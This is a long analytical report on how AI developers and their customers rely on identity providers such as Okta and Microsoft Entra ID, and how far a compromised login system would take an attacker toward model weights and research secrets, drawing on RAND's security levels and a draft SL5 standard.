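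Okta reports that two of its products are now authorized for US military use at a level called IL5. This outside check is evidence about those products, but it doesn't show whether Okta's support desk would handle another breach better.

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (July 2026) gives more figures for the company's Secure Future Initiative. It reports that phishing-resistant MFA protects 99.97% of user and device pairs and that Microsoft has removed 1.4 million unused applications. It also puts "cross-boundary credential isolation" at 98.7%, up from about 94% in April 2025. This work removes secrets that an intruder could use to move between tenants, as Midnight Blizzard did.

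A more detailed list from Microsoft, based on data from November 2025, shows how much was then unfinished:

- About 95% of the machines that sign Entra ID tokens had moved to confidential computing, which protects data in memory while a program is using it.
- Standard code libraries checked more than 94% of Entra ID tokens within Microsoft.
- A programme to reduce applications' most powerful permissions was 78% complete.
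- More than 72% of services met the company's standard for log formats.

In June 2026, Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Azure, said that Microsoft had already moved token signing into confidential computing, according to Converge Digest. Standard libraries reduce the risk of a mistake in one team's custom code, but a mistake in a library can affect every application that uses it. Storm-0558 could read business email partly because developers had trusted a Microsoft library that lacked a necessary check.

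The percentages cover only what Microsoft knows it has, so the MFA figure might leave out an account in a forgotten test tenant, like the one Midnight Blizzard used. Microsoft has tried to deal with this by deleting old tenants and creating a controlled set for testing.

Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives that have reached their target, three that are close and twelve with significant progress. The November list had 29 objectives, so if that number has not changed, 11 are in none of these groups.

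Outsiders can check very few of these figures. They can see that Microsoft is more open about cloud flaws, since it published 53 entries in 2025 for flaws that required no action from customers. But outsiders found serious problems that the programme had missed, including the flaw Mollema found in 2025. The Entra Connect Health flaw appeared on July 23, 2026, less than two weeks after the July report, and exposed an old certificate that Microsoft had failed to delete.

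Critics also question Microsoft's priorities. The company compared its security effort to 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025). Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejects the claim that this was the largest such effort in history, because Microsoft did not halt work on its main products as it had for a security overhaul in 2002. It still considers the company sincere about improving.

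### Running one's own login software

A company can avoid depending on Okta or Microsoft for login by running its own identity provider. No outside support desk then holds its administrators' session tokens, and a signing key stolen from Microsoft doesn't work on its applications. An intruder who wants to enter many such companies has to attack each one's system separately. But each company then has to protect its own keys, monitor its own server and install security fixes promptly.

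Apereo CAS is an open-source single sign-on program that many organizations run themselves. On September 8, 2026, Apereo's *CAS Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) announced a flaw in its 7.3 versions. The public login page accepted a "theme" value with each request, and an attacker could hide commands in that value for the server to run. The attack required no password and worked whether or not the organization used themes.

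Between October 4 and 9, someone broke into three companies that used CAS. The security company CrowdStrike, which published its findings on December 7, did not observe the initial break-ins but thought the likely route was a flaw in CAS for which a fix had been available for almost four weeks. *AI-Assisted Hacker Breaches Apereo CAS Servers, Steals About 9,000 MFA Secrets* (The Hacker News, 2026) notes that the flaw had no CVE number, which may have made it harder for companies to track.

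*CrowdStrike warns of AI-assisted attacks on Apereo CAS* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the intruder at a US logistics firm copied the staff directory, changed four passwords and generated login tickets for six applications. It also reports that the intruder at a multinational insurer stole signing keys and about 9,000 of the secrets that authenticator apps use to calculate login codes. A thief could use the signing keys to forge logins, much as Storm-0558 did, but only for the insurer's applications and only until the insurer replaced the keys.

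At a US insurer, the intruder needed about six minutes to figure out how the company's own encryption code worked and used it to recover a directory password. The intruder then took more passwords and a certificate's private key. The session lasted 74 minutes, according to *Apereo hacks show how hard an experienced hacker can go* (2026).

CrowdStrike concluded that a person was directing an AI model, probably a customized version of the Chinese open-source model GLM. Commands arrived in rapid bursts, separated by pauses of eight to 21 minutes in which the person apparently chose the next step. CrowdStrike's claim that the skill barrier for such attacks had "effectively collapsed" goes further than its evidence, because its head of intelligence, Adam Meyers, also attributed the campaign's potential impact to a "more savvy user". The speed of the attack is well supported and is a serious problem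 for a company with nobody watching its login server at night.

Meyers said companies could still defend themselves. Installing the update would have closed the likely route. CrowdStrike also recommends limiting the server's outbound connections, watching for unexpected programs started by CAS, and restricting tools such as Python. Limiting outbound connections might not have helped the US insurer, where the intruder used no separate control channel. Keeping the signing keys in hardware would have made them harder to copy, but someone running commands on the login server might still have been able to generate tickets.

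Organizations can also have far less than four weeks to install a fix before attacks begin. Two hacking groups began attacking within 24 hours of the December 2025 disclosure of React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software, SiliconANGLE reported. By comparison, Microsoft fixed the 2025 Entra ID flaw for all its customers in three days, and they didn't have to do anything.

For a company without a large security team, a hosted provider is therefore probably safer. Self-hosting makes more sense for an organization that can install fixes within hours, monitor its servers constantly and afford hardware protection for its keys. Such an organization could also use a hosted provider for everyday applications and a separate login system for its most sensitive ones. That separation would work only if the hosted provider's administrators could not reset accounts in the other system, and if nobody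 stored its credentials in email, support tickets or a password manager that the everyday login could open.

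## Which identity providers frontier AI developers rely on

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) states that login to the computers on which the company trains its models is built on Microsoft Entra ID. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains how the company guards its model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model, but does not name its identity provider.

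The developers' customers log in through separate systems, and the developers share suppliers for these. An intruder who takes over a customer's ChatGPT account can read that customer's conversations but can't access the model's weights. A supplier's name on a developer's list therefore means little unless the reader knows which logins that supplier handles.

Most of the evidence comes from the developers' posts, contract terms and job advertisements, and from suppliers' marketing. The job advertisements are useful because a company has to tell applicants what they will work on, but these advertisements often describe systems the company hopes to build rather than those it already has.

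### Staff login

In contract terms that appear to date from November 2024, OpenAI told customers that its staff use single sign-on for the outside services involved in delivering its products, and must pass MFA at "OpenAI's identity provider". It did not name the provider. OpenAI's suppliers must also use single sign-on with MFA, and must cancel a departing worker's credentials within one business day. It makes sense to hold suppliers to these rules because Lapsus$ reached Okta's customers through a support contractor.

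In June 2026, OpenAI's job advertisement *Security Reliability Engineer* listed the design of "platforms such as Microsoft Entra" among the duties, so OpenAI was still using Entra two years after its post about research computers. The engineer's team supports both internal services and research environments, so Entra may handle office logins too, but the advertisement doesn't confirm this. Another OpenAI advertisement, *Senior Staff Software Engineer, Identity Infrastructure Engineering*, still online in October, mentions "identity providers" in the plural. OpenAI may have more than one, or the recruiter may have been describing the field in general.

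OpenAI's staff also use hardware security keys, according to *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members*, an announcement by Yubico, which makes the keys. IT Brief New Zealand also reported this in its coverage of the announcement. The announcement was mainly about customers in Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives approved security teams AI models for defensive work. OpenAI now requires these customers to use hardware-backed passkeys.

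Members' login settings turn off weaker methods, and Yubico described this protection as identical to what OpenAI uses internally. If it is identical, a caller could not persuade an OpenAI employee to fall back on a code, the way phone phishers persuaded people elsewhere in 2026.

Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it used single sign-on, MFA with hardware keys and automatic session timeouts, but it did not name its identity provider. Nor did it name one in a later job advertisement for its access management team.

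Another Anthropic advertisement, reposted on a jobs site, is for an engineer to run Google Workspace and Slack. This does not establish whether Anthropic's staff log in through Google. Google Workspace can serve as an identity provider, but many companies use Google for email and another provider for login. The engineer would set up "the application side of SSO connections" and work with a separate identity team, which is compatible with either arrangement.

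Anthropic's joint product with Okta doesn't answer the question, because it concerns how Anthropic's customers connect Claude to their own applications.

### Access to research computers and model weights

OpenAI used Microsoft's Entra ID to manage logins to its research computers, according to a description it published on June 5, 2024. Entra ID could require extra verification when a new session looked risky, and it flagged unusual logins. The computers ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud and used Kubernetes, a program that distributes work across many machines. OpenAI also had its own detection tools but withheld the details.

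Logging in did not by itself open the storage that held model weights. For that, OpenAI had built a system called AccessManager, which worked roughly like this:

1. A researcher searched for the data or system she needed, and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, suggested roles that would give her access to it.
2. She requested a role, and AccessManager sent the request to the approvers set by the policy for that resource.
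3. For storage containing weights, the policy required "multi-party approval".
4. AccessManager granted access for a fixed period, after which it lapsed unless she renewed it.

GPT-4 was meant to steer people towards narrow roles, because busy staff tend to ask for a broad one that is sure to work. People reviewed its suggestions.

When access is temporary, an intruder who takes over a researcher's account may find that it cannot open the weights. The intruder then has to request access, and an approver may wonder why the researcher wants it. An intruder who arrives while a grant is active avoids this check, so the length of the grants, which OpenAI did not disclose, matters a great deal.

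OpenAI also required access to the storage to pass through Azure's own authentication and authorization. Apparently, AccessManager decided who should have access and Azure enforced the decision. OpenAI did not say whether approvers logged in to AccessManager through Entra ID.

OpenAI applied similar rules to the software that configures its research computers. More than one party had to approve a change before it took effect, and a key management service held passwords and service account credentials. Without such rules, an intruder might have been able to rewrite the configuration instead of requesting access. OpenAI acknowledged that research sometimes requires exceptions, with other controls to compensate, but did not say how common the exceptions were.

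OpenAI's *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform*, a job advertisement online in June 2026, shows that OpenAI was still using Access Manager (now written as two words) and wanted to extend it to AI agents. The person hired would also replace "broad standing privilege", meaning wide access that never expires, with access graded by risk. This suggests that some people or programs at OpenAI still had such access, although not necessarily to model weights.

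The same advertisement mentions protecting weights across "multiple cloud environments", whereas the 2024 post described only Azure. OpenAI's list of suppliers that handle business customers' data, updated on June 2, 2026, names Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, Amazon and Cerebras as cloud infrastructure providers. Running a model requires its weights, so some of these clouds presumably hold copies of released models. Neither the list nor the advertisements name an identity provider for these clouds. Although the 2024 post is good evidence of how much OpenAI relied on Entra ID then, it is not a reliable guide to where all its weights are now.

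Anthropic published its report when it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied "AI Safety Level 3", a stricter set of protections. It said it had added more than 100 security controls. Its rules for weights resemble OpenAI's, but it gave more detail about the request itself:

| | OpenAI, June 2024 | Anthropic, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity provider | Microsoft Entra ID | Not named |
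| Approval | "Multi-party" | A second party, at the time of the request |
| Physical security key | Not mentioned | Required |
| Stated reason | Not mentioned | Required |
| Duration | Expires unless renewed | Expires automatically |
| Data leaving the secure environment | Only to approved destinations | Limits on the rate |

"Not mentioned" does not mean that OpenAI lacked the control. Its staff may already have used hardware keys in 2024, for example.

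Anthropic intended its approval rule to make the takeover of any one account less likely to expose the model weights. It also limits how fast data can leave. Because the weights are very large files, an intruder would need a long time to copy them, which gives the security team longer to notice. Anthropic called this control preliminary and said the limits were not yet as low as it wanted. OpenAI's list of approved destinations would not slow down an intruder who managed to send data to a destination on the list.

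Anthropic also requires the cloud companies that run its models to have equivalent controls, including MFA and approval for access, so the login systems those companies' staff use matter too.

Anthropic said it was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, and it did not design this level of protection to stop states that specifically target the company. By April 2026, it had its own authorization engine and a central system for requesting access, according to Anthropic's *Engineering Manager, Access Management*. The manager would be responsible for finding and removing unneeded access, so Anthropic, like OpenAI, was still working on excessive permissions.

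### How customers log in

A company that buys ChatGPT or Claude for its staff can have them log in through its identity provider. The company first proves that it controls its email domain by adding a code to the domain's public records, then exchanges settings with the AI developer. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all support Okta, Entra ID and Google Workspace, so some customers log in to these developers' products through Google, which develops competing models.

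An AI developer has to make single sign-on work with dozens of identity providers, and WorkOS sells software that handles this. *WorkOS raises $100M Series C, hits $2B valuation* (Grinich, 2026) lists 17 AI and software companies that use WorkOS, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Cursor and Perplexity. Michael Grinich founded WorkOS and was announcing an investment in it, so he had an incentive to list well-known customers. He did not say what each one buys.

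The developers' own pages confirm part of his list. Anthropic's *Set up single sign-on (SSO)*, online in November 2026, says that the company uses WorkOS to verify domains and set up single sign-on. OpenAI's June 2026 supplier list also includes WorkOS, for customers who choose to use it. xAI's *Organization Management*, updated in October 2026, explains how to connect an identity provider to its model Grok but doesn't name a supplier, so the evidence for xAI comes from WorkOS alone.

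OpenAI may have since moved away from WorkOS. In June, OpenAI's *SSO Overview* sent customers to WorkOS's website for the full list of supported identity providers. By December, OpenAI had rewritten the page and no longer mentioned WorkOS, though it may have changed only the text and kept the supplier.

These sources do not establish whether WorkOS also checks the signed tokens when employees log in. If it does, a failure in its checks could let an intruder into customers' workspaces at several AI developers at once. Even if it doesn't, an intruder who controlled the setup could change which identity provider a workspace trusts, much as the intruder at 1Password tried to do in 2023.

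Developers added single sign-on late. In Sacra's *Michael Grinich, CEO of WorkOS, on AI startups getting enterprise-ready at launch*, Grinich recalls Anthropic's staff telling him they had sold to huge companies for a year without it. Customers had relaxed their usual security rules in 2023 and 2024 to avoid falling behind on AI, then began to insist on them again.

OpenAI's customer login has involved at least three suppliers:

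| Supplier | Role | Who runs the system | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okta | Authenticates users through its Auth0 service | Okta | OpenAI's supplier list, June 2026 |
| Ory | Supplies Hydra, a program that issues OAuth tokens | OpenAI | Ory's case study and announcements |
| WorkOS | Connects business customers' identity systems | WorkOS | OpenAI's supplier list, June 2026 |

OpenAI is a customer of Ory, which makes open-source login software, according to Ory's case study *Fortifying the Front Line* (2026). Ory says OpenAI wanted to host its own customer login, test changes to the login pages and see more of what was happening inside the system, which most suppliers could not offer. Benjamin Billings, who works on identity at OpenAI, spoke in the case study of "owning our identity processes". Under the arrangement Ory describes, OpenAI hosts the software itself at first but could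 move to a hosted service later.

It is unclear how much of Okta's role Ory has taken over. OSTechNix quotes a report in The New Stack that OpenAI replaced its old login system with Ory's Hydra, for 900 million weekly users. But Okta was on OpenAI's supplier list in April 2025 and was still there in June 2026. The two systems may have run side by side for a long time, since an undated quotation published by Ory describes traffic moving to an "internal system" before the work was complete. They may also do different jobs, with Okta's Auth0 checking who the user is and Hydra then issuing the tokens. Or OpenAI may have moved consumers first, which would fit with the supplier list covering only its business products and its API.

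Ory is not on that list. This fits its role, since a company that supplies software for OpenAI to run need not handle customer data. A break-in at Ory's offices would therefore not expose ChatGPT sessions in the way that the 2023 break-in at Okta's support desk exposed administrators' sessions, although a flaw in Hydra could still expose ChatGPT sessions.

Whatever the supplier, much of a business customer's protection depends on the customer's own identity provider. OpenAI tells customers to set their MFA and device rules in that provider. According to the December version of OpenAI's help page, one connection to an identity provider can serve ChatGPT, the API, advertising accounts and the console where administrators manage them all. Each product can require single sign-on separately, but an intruder who takes over the customer's provider may be able to enter all four.

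OpenAI lets the owner of a workspace that requires single sign-on exempt members, such as contractors, whose email addresses belong to other domains. Some existing members received exemptions automatically when OpenAI introduced the setting, so an owner who has never looked at the list of exemptions may not know who can still log in another way.

Customers can also lock themselves out. If a company requires single sign-on for Claude and lets its signing certificate expire, nobody there can log in to replace it. An owner then has to write to Anthropic's support team, which verifies ownership and helps restore access. The security of this process depends on how well the team verifies ownership.

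### Identity providers that authorize AI agents

On June 18, 2026, Okta (2026) announced a test programme in which it helps decide what Claude can reach inside a customer's other applications. Claude connects to these applications through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking AI models to tools and data. Employees have often had to approve each connection themselves, and some companies have given agents long-lived credentials instead.

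The new arrangement uses Cross App Access, an open extension of OAuth whose development Okta leads. It works like this:

1. An administrator authorizes Claude's connection to an application, such as the project-planning tool Asana, once for the whole company, and chooses which Okta groups may use it.
2. When Claude needs to do something in Asana for an employee, it requests access through Okta.
3. Okta checks the request against the company's rules, issues a token with limited permissions and logs the event.
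4. If the employee leaves, the administrator deactivates her Okta account, and Claude loses the access it had through her.

Seven application makers took part at the start, including Asana, Atlassian, Canva and Figma. The customers included Ramp, Webflow and HubSpot.

This gives Okta more authority than it has in an ordinary login, because it also determines whether an AI system may act for an employee inside an application. An intruder with a customer's Okta administrator account could already enter many applications as an employee, and might now also connect Claude to an application for everyone in the company with a single change. The security team might struggle to recognize the resulting activity as an attack, because it expects Claude to read many documents.

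For most companies the exchange is probably still worthwhile. Untracked credentials let the intruder back into Cloudflare in November 2023, and Cross App Access replaces some such credentials with permissions that an administrator can see and cancel in one place. It only helps with applications that support it, so a company that connects Claude to any other application with an old API token still has the same problem.

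Okta can also add agents built with Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents to its directory and assign each one a human owner. Another Okta product checks Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's product for large organizations, for dormant accounts and unsafe settings.

Software that uses OpenAI's models can also authenticate through Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID. OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for Microsoft Azure* explains how a customer's program can present an Entra ID token instead of a permanent OpenAI key, which could leak. But OpenAI then has to trust the customer's Entra tenant to identify software as well as people.

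OpenAI and Anthropic plan to control their internal agents with access systems they built themselves. OpenAI's June 2026 advertisement calls for limiting agents' permissions to particular actions and periods, recording who is responsible, and not sharing credentials. Anthropic's advertisement describes access for autonomous agents as a problem that "few companies have encountered yet" and calls for agents to follow the same principle of minimum access as human engineers. The advertisements describe goals and don't include how much access the companies' agents already have.

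The identity suppliers also use the developers' models to look for flaws in their own products. Okta, a member of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, uses the model Claude Mythos Preview to find vulnerabilities faster. Ory joined OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and points out that any improvement to Hydra also protects OpenAI. But Hydra's code is public, so attackers can search it with capable models too. OpenAI has to install any fix itself, as do organizations that run Apereo CAS.

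## How far a compromised identity provider would carry an attacker toward model weights

An attacker who could log in as any employee of an AI developer could probably open the company's email, chat and internal documents within minutes. Reaching the model weights would take longer, because developers put further checks in front of them. But some of those checks may rely on the same identity provider to confirm who is requesting access, and the attacker would pass those too.

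None of the intrusions in the earlier sections is reported to have ended in the theft of a frontier model's weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US policy research organization RAND, counts at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Neither leak has a known link to an identity provider.

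The lack of known cases is only weak reassurance, because copying weights leaves the originals in place and the theft may go unnoticed. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Which barriers would fail with the login

Suppose an attacker can log in remotely as any employee, including administrators, but has no other access to the developer. A stolen signing key like Storm-0558's, or a flaw like the one Mollema found, could come close to this. A phone phisher usually gets one account at a time and would face more obstacles. Whether each control in front of the weights holds depends on how the developer has built it:

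| Control | Holds if | Fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by a second person | The approval system itself checks the approver's hardware key | Approvers log in through the compromised provider |
| Hardware security key | The weight storage checks the key | Only the provider checks the key |
| Access that expires | Renewal requires something the attacker cannot forge | The attacker can request a renewal and approve it |
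| Waiting period before a change | Staff see the proposed change and can block it | Alerts go only to mailboxes the attacker controls |
| Limit on outgoing data | Hardware limits the total | An administrator can log in and raise the limit |
| Isolated network | It has no connection to the outside | Staff can reach it remotely with the same login |
| Encryption of the weights | The decryption key never leaves protected hardware | A key service releases the key to anyone with a valid login |

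AI developers emphasize approval by two people more than any other control. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* recommends "two-party control" for every system used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models, with the same kind of temporary, approved access that protects Anthropic's own weights. This defends well against one dishonest employee, or a thief with one stolen account, because either would need to convince an honest colleague. But an attacker who can impersonate any employee can make the request as one and approve it as another. OpenAI has not said how its approvers log in, so outsiders can't tell whether its approval rule would still work if Entra ID were compromised.

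An attacker who can forge login tokens can bypass hardware keys if only the identity provider checks them. If the system storing the weights checks the key itself, the attacker needs the physical device. This protection fails if the system lets someone register a replacement key with only a valid login, because the attacker can then register their own.

A waiting period gives employees time to notice an impostor acting in their names. RAND recommends at least 24 hours between the proposal and approval of any change to the code that controls access to weights. The delay is meant to counter an attacker who has taken over several employees' devices and tries to propose and approve a malicious change overnight. It would work equally well against forged logins, but only if someone looks at the pending changes. Some of the 2026 phone phishers deleted security notifications from their victims' mailboxes,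 so email alerts alone would not be enough.

Limits on outgoing data work because weights are so large. In one of RAND's examples, researchers can run any code on a server that holds the weights, but the server returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour. Copying a one-terabyte model at that rate would take about 285 years.

RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of one gigabyte a month, with a cap of perhaps 50 accounts. A thief with one account would need more than 80 years to copy the same model, but an attacker who could use all 50 would need only 20 months. RAND warns that a copy compressed to four bits per weight can still perform decently, so if the original uses 16 bits per weight, the attacker could finish in five months. A limit on the total is much safer than a quota for each account, and RAND proposes one as well, for example 1% of the weights' size per year.

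Some experts told RAND that such limits are extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and very disruptive. Their advantage against an attacker with valid logins is that they don't depend on knowing who is making a request.

Developers that rent computers also depend on the cloud company's login checks. NVIDIA's *Security and Identity Management* calls for AI clouds to support logins through OpenID Connect and to run the usual checks on each token. An attacker with the identity provider's signing key could forge a token that passes these checks.

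Programs in the research environment that share a service or credential can also fail together. In August 2026, after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI reconfigured its research environment to remove potentially vulnerable shared services and reduce standing privileges, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

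### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and used their views to define five security levels. Each level describes the attackers a system should be able to withstand and the minimum controls it would probably need. RAND intended the levels as benchmarks, not a formal standard.

| Level | Attackers | Login and approval | Protection of the weights | Independent layers |
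|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Single sign-on and MFA | Encryption and access logs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | Hardware keys for sensitive actions | Storage only on servers, not laptops | Not specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Two people approve changes to sensitive code | Interfaces that make copying difficult | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | A 24-hour review period | Separate storage with hardware limits on output | 4 |
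| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody works on the system alone | An isolated network or specialized hardware | 8 |

Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it. At SL1, RAND recommends single sign-on to reduce the number of places to attack, by "limiting the number of distinct ways to authenticate with corporate systems". MFA at this level usually means a password and a code from a text message or app, which the 2026 callers could collect over the phone.

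SL2 adds "FIDO authentication/hardware security keys" for anyone who accesses the weights, code that can reach them, or settings that affect security. (FIDO is the standard behind hardware keys and passkeys.) Users must present the key for every such action, or again after a short period such as 60 seconds. A thief with a copied session token would soon be blocked from these actions. But if the identity provider checks the key, an attacker who could forge the provider's tokens might still be able to perform them.

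The rules on outside services begin in earnest at SL3:

- "No third-party service has access to the weights."
- "No one has persistent access".
- Any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material must have security "commensurate with that of the organization".

If an identity provider's token is enough to open the storage that holds the weights, whoever controls the provider can get in, even though the provider doesn't store the weights itself. On a strict reading of SL3, a developer would have to either add a check that the provider can't satisfy or establish that the provider's security matches the developer's own. The second would be difficult because customers can inspect very little of how Microsoft and Okta protect their signing keys.

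SL3 also limits how many people may have each kind of access. RAND suggests at most 100 people for flexible access with limited output, 50 for direct access on an isolated network, and 20 for making copies. Some experts wanted only the low tens to have any authorization at all. A short list helps against bribery and phishing because there are fewer people to target. It helps much less against a compromised provider, because the attacker needs only the names of one or two people on the list.

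RAND defines an independent security layer as one that must "remain secure even if all other layers are completely undermined". Suppose a developer protects its weights with a login, an approval system and an encryption service, and both the approval system and the encryption service accept the login provider's tokens. A compromised provider would then undermine all three. They would not count as independent under RAND's definition, and the developer would fall short of even the two layers required at SL3.

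At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware for the most critical protections. It calls for "hardware-enforced limits on output rate", such as cables with limited bandwidth, so that all connections together carry no more than perhaps 5% of the weights' size in a year. An attacker with a stolen administrator account cannot increase a cable's capacity. RAND also says that outsiders must never get "access to weights or the protected setup", and it doubts that standard cloud services could meet the isolation requirements.

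At SL5, weights stay on a "completely isolated network" or inside specialized hardware that can run and fine-tune a model but cannot output its weights. In 2024, RAND thought SL5 was impossible to achieve at the time and expected developers to need help from the national security community. Its experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 was enough to stop any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

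RAND warns that compromising a "credentials authority", a system that issues credentials others trust, can give attackers much more access than they had before. It cites the SolarWinds intrusion, in which attackers forged Microsoft cloud tokens. It also lists Storm-0558 and the 2022 Okta breach among supply-chain attacks, and says the Okta breach let Lapsus$ access 366 companies. That was an early worst-case count, which Okta later reduced to two. The correction doesn't weaken RAND's general point, but Storm-0558 is much better evidence for it.

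### The 2026 draft standard for SL5

Two years later, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposed requirements for the highest level, SL5. It is a draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, although contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft. The requirements are meant to stop attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 people working for years, a budget of up to $1 billion and the infrastructure of a state.

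The central requirement is an "air-gapped SL5 Network with no external network connections". The network has no connection to the internet or to the developer's ordinary office network, though encrypted links may join its own sites. Inside it, "Weight Enclaves" contain the machines that work directly with weights. Staff cannot write and run code interactively in these enclaves, and every program must pass testing and be cryptographically signed before it runs there. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth is meant to prevent theft "even if other security measures fail". Larger transfers must go on encrypted storage devices.

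A cloud identity provider could not log anyone in to a network that had no connection to it, so the developer would have to run a separate login system inside. An attacker who controlled Okta or Entra ID could create valid tokens but could not use them to enter the network. The internal login system would still be a single point of failure that an insider, or an attacker who had found another way in, could exploit.

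The draft contains little about how that internal login should work. Its section on identification and authentication has one control, which covers AI chips rather than staff. The control requires the chips to authenticate to one another with hardware-protected keys, without relying on the computers that house them. Thiergart and colleagues limited this first version to measures that take years to prepare, and left most other controls to existing government standards.

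The draft does require two people to authorize sensitive operations: "At least one SenL-5 custodian must participate in dual authorization for weight operations". SenL-5 is the highest of the draft's five staff-vetting ranks. Developers may enforce the rule through "cryptographic split-knowledge mechanisms or multi-party authorization workflows", but split knowledge can protect better against an impostor. It gives two people each part of a secret, and neither part works alone. An attacker who can log in as both people still has neither part, unless they stored the parts somewhere those logins can reach. A workflow may only record that two accounts clicked "approve", in which case the same attacker could supply both approvals. The next version would be stronger if it required approvals that don't depend on the network's ordinary login system.

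Isolation on this scale would change how developers train models. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the bandwidth limit might rule out training one model across several distant sites. Researchers would have to work from specially built rooms, where two authorized people must be present at all times. A company competing to release the next model has strong reasons to delay such isolation.

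### Research secrets are much closer to the login

Like model weights, the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems are worth stealing, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's framework to cover them. For language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, equivalent to getting almost three times as much out of the same computers each year. A competitor who stole a few years of such improvements could save a lot of time and money.

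These secrets are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. At many companies, employees can open email, chat and the internal wiki through single sign-on with no second approval and no daily limit on how much they read, so an attacker with staff logins could start reading immediately. The intruder at Cloudflare searched the company's wiki and tickets this way, and Midnight Blizzard used passwords it found in Microsoft's email to gain further access. Stolen documents might similarly show an attacker how a developer protects its weights and who can approve access to them.

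The output limits that protect weights do little to protect ideas, because an important idea may fit on a page. RAND's example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour would still let out roughly 65,000 words of plain text in that time.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues instead make compartmentalization the main defence, giving each employee and system access to only part of the developer's secrets. They define five insight security levels, with stricter separation from the second level upward. The third level adds formal data classification and divides the company's network into segments. The highest two may require isolated facilities, government-style vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communications.

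Compartments would greatly reduce what an attacker could steal by phishing one researcher over the phone. They would do less against an attacker who controlled the identity provider, if access to each compartment depends on the provider's groups. An administrator, or someone posing as one, could add an account to every group. To protect against this, a developer would have to keep its most valuable research on a system with a separate login and member list.

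Locking up research would be much more disruptive than locking up weights, since researchers need to discuss ideas all day but rarely need to copy a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a developer might reasonably aim for the fourth security level for its weights and only the second for its research. At such a company, a compromised provider would endanger the research far more than the weights.

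Such secrets can also leak in ways that better logins would not prevent. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even the least capable attackers could exploit human weaknesses, such as an employee who says too much at a conference.

### Five developers and one provider

Whether a shared identity provider makes the AI industry safer depends partly on arithmetic. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the calculation and are not estimates of any company's risk.

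Suppose five developers each run a separate login system, and each has an independent 10% chance of a serious breach in a given year. The chance that at least one suffers a breach that year is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, while the chance that all five do is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%.

Now suppose that all five use the same provider, which has a 2% chance of a breach that exposes every customer, and that they face no other risk. There is then a 2% chance that all five are breached and a 98% chance that none are. Sharing a provider has made it about 20 times less likely that at least one is breached, but 2,000 times more likely that all five are.

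The first comparison matters more if one theft is enough to cause the harm, which is a reasonable way to think about weights. RAND points out that someone who has stolen a model can run it without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and stealing four more models of similar ability would add little to the danger. A single low-risk provider would then be the better choice.

For other harms, simultaneous breaches matter more. A saboteur might want to disrupt every leading developer in the same week. A spy collecting research secrets would gain from breaching each additional company, because different developers know different things. Separate systems would be better in these cases, even though they would be breached more often.

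The example is too kind to the shared provider. Developers would still face phishing, bribery and mistakes of their own, and a provider that served all five would attract more determined attackers. If the provider's yearly risk is *q* and each developer keeps a separate risk *p*, the chances become:

- at least one breach: 1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)⁵
- all five: *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*⁵

| Arrangement | At least one breach | All five |
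|---|---|---|
| Separate systems, 10% risk each | 41% | 0.001% |
| Shared provider at 2%, no other risk | 2% | 2% |
| Shared provider at 2%, developers keep 5% each | 24% | 2% |
| Shared provider at 10%, developers keep 5% each | 30% | 10% |
| Shared provider at 2%, developers keep 10% each | 42% | 2% |

If each developer keeps a 5% risk of its own, sharing a provider no longer cuts the chance of at least one breach by a factor of 20, or even by half. If sharing doesn't reduce the developers' own risks at all, it makes both outcomes worse, but a small reduction is enough to lower the chance of at least one breach. Each developer's own risk has to fall from 10% to just under 9.6% if the provider's risk is 2%, and to about 8% if the provider's risk is 10%.

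The example also understates the risk of separate systems, because their risks are not fully independent. The same callers can phone employees at all five companies. Developers that run the same login software share its flaws, as three companies using Apereo CAS discovered in October 2026. The true chance of five breaches in one year would be well above 0.001%.

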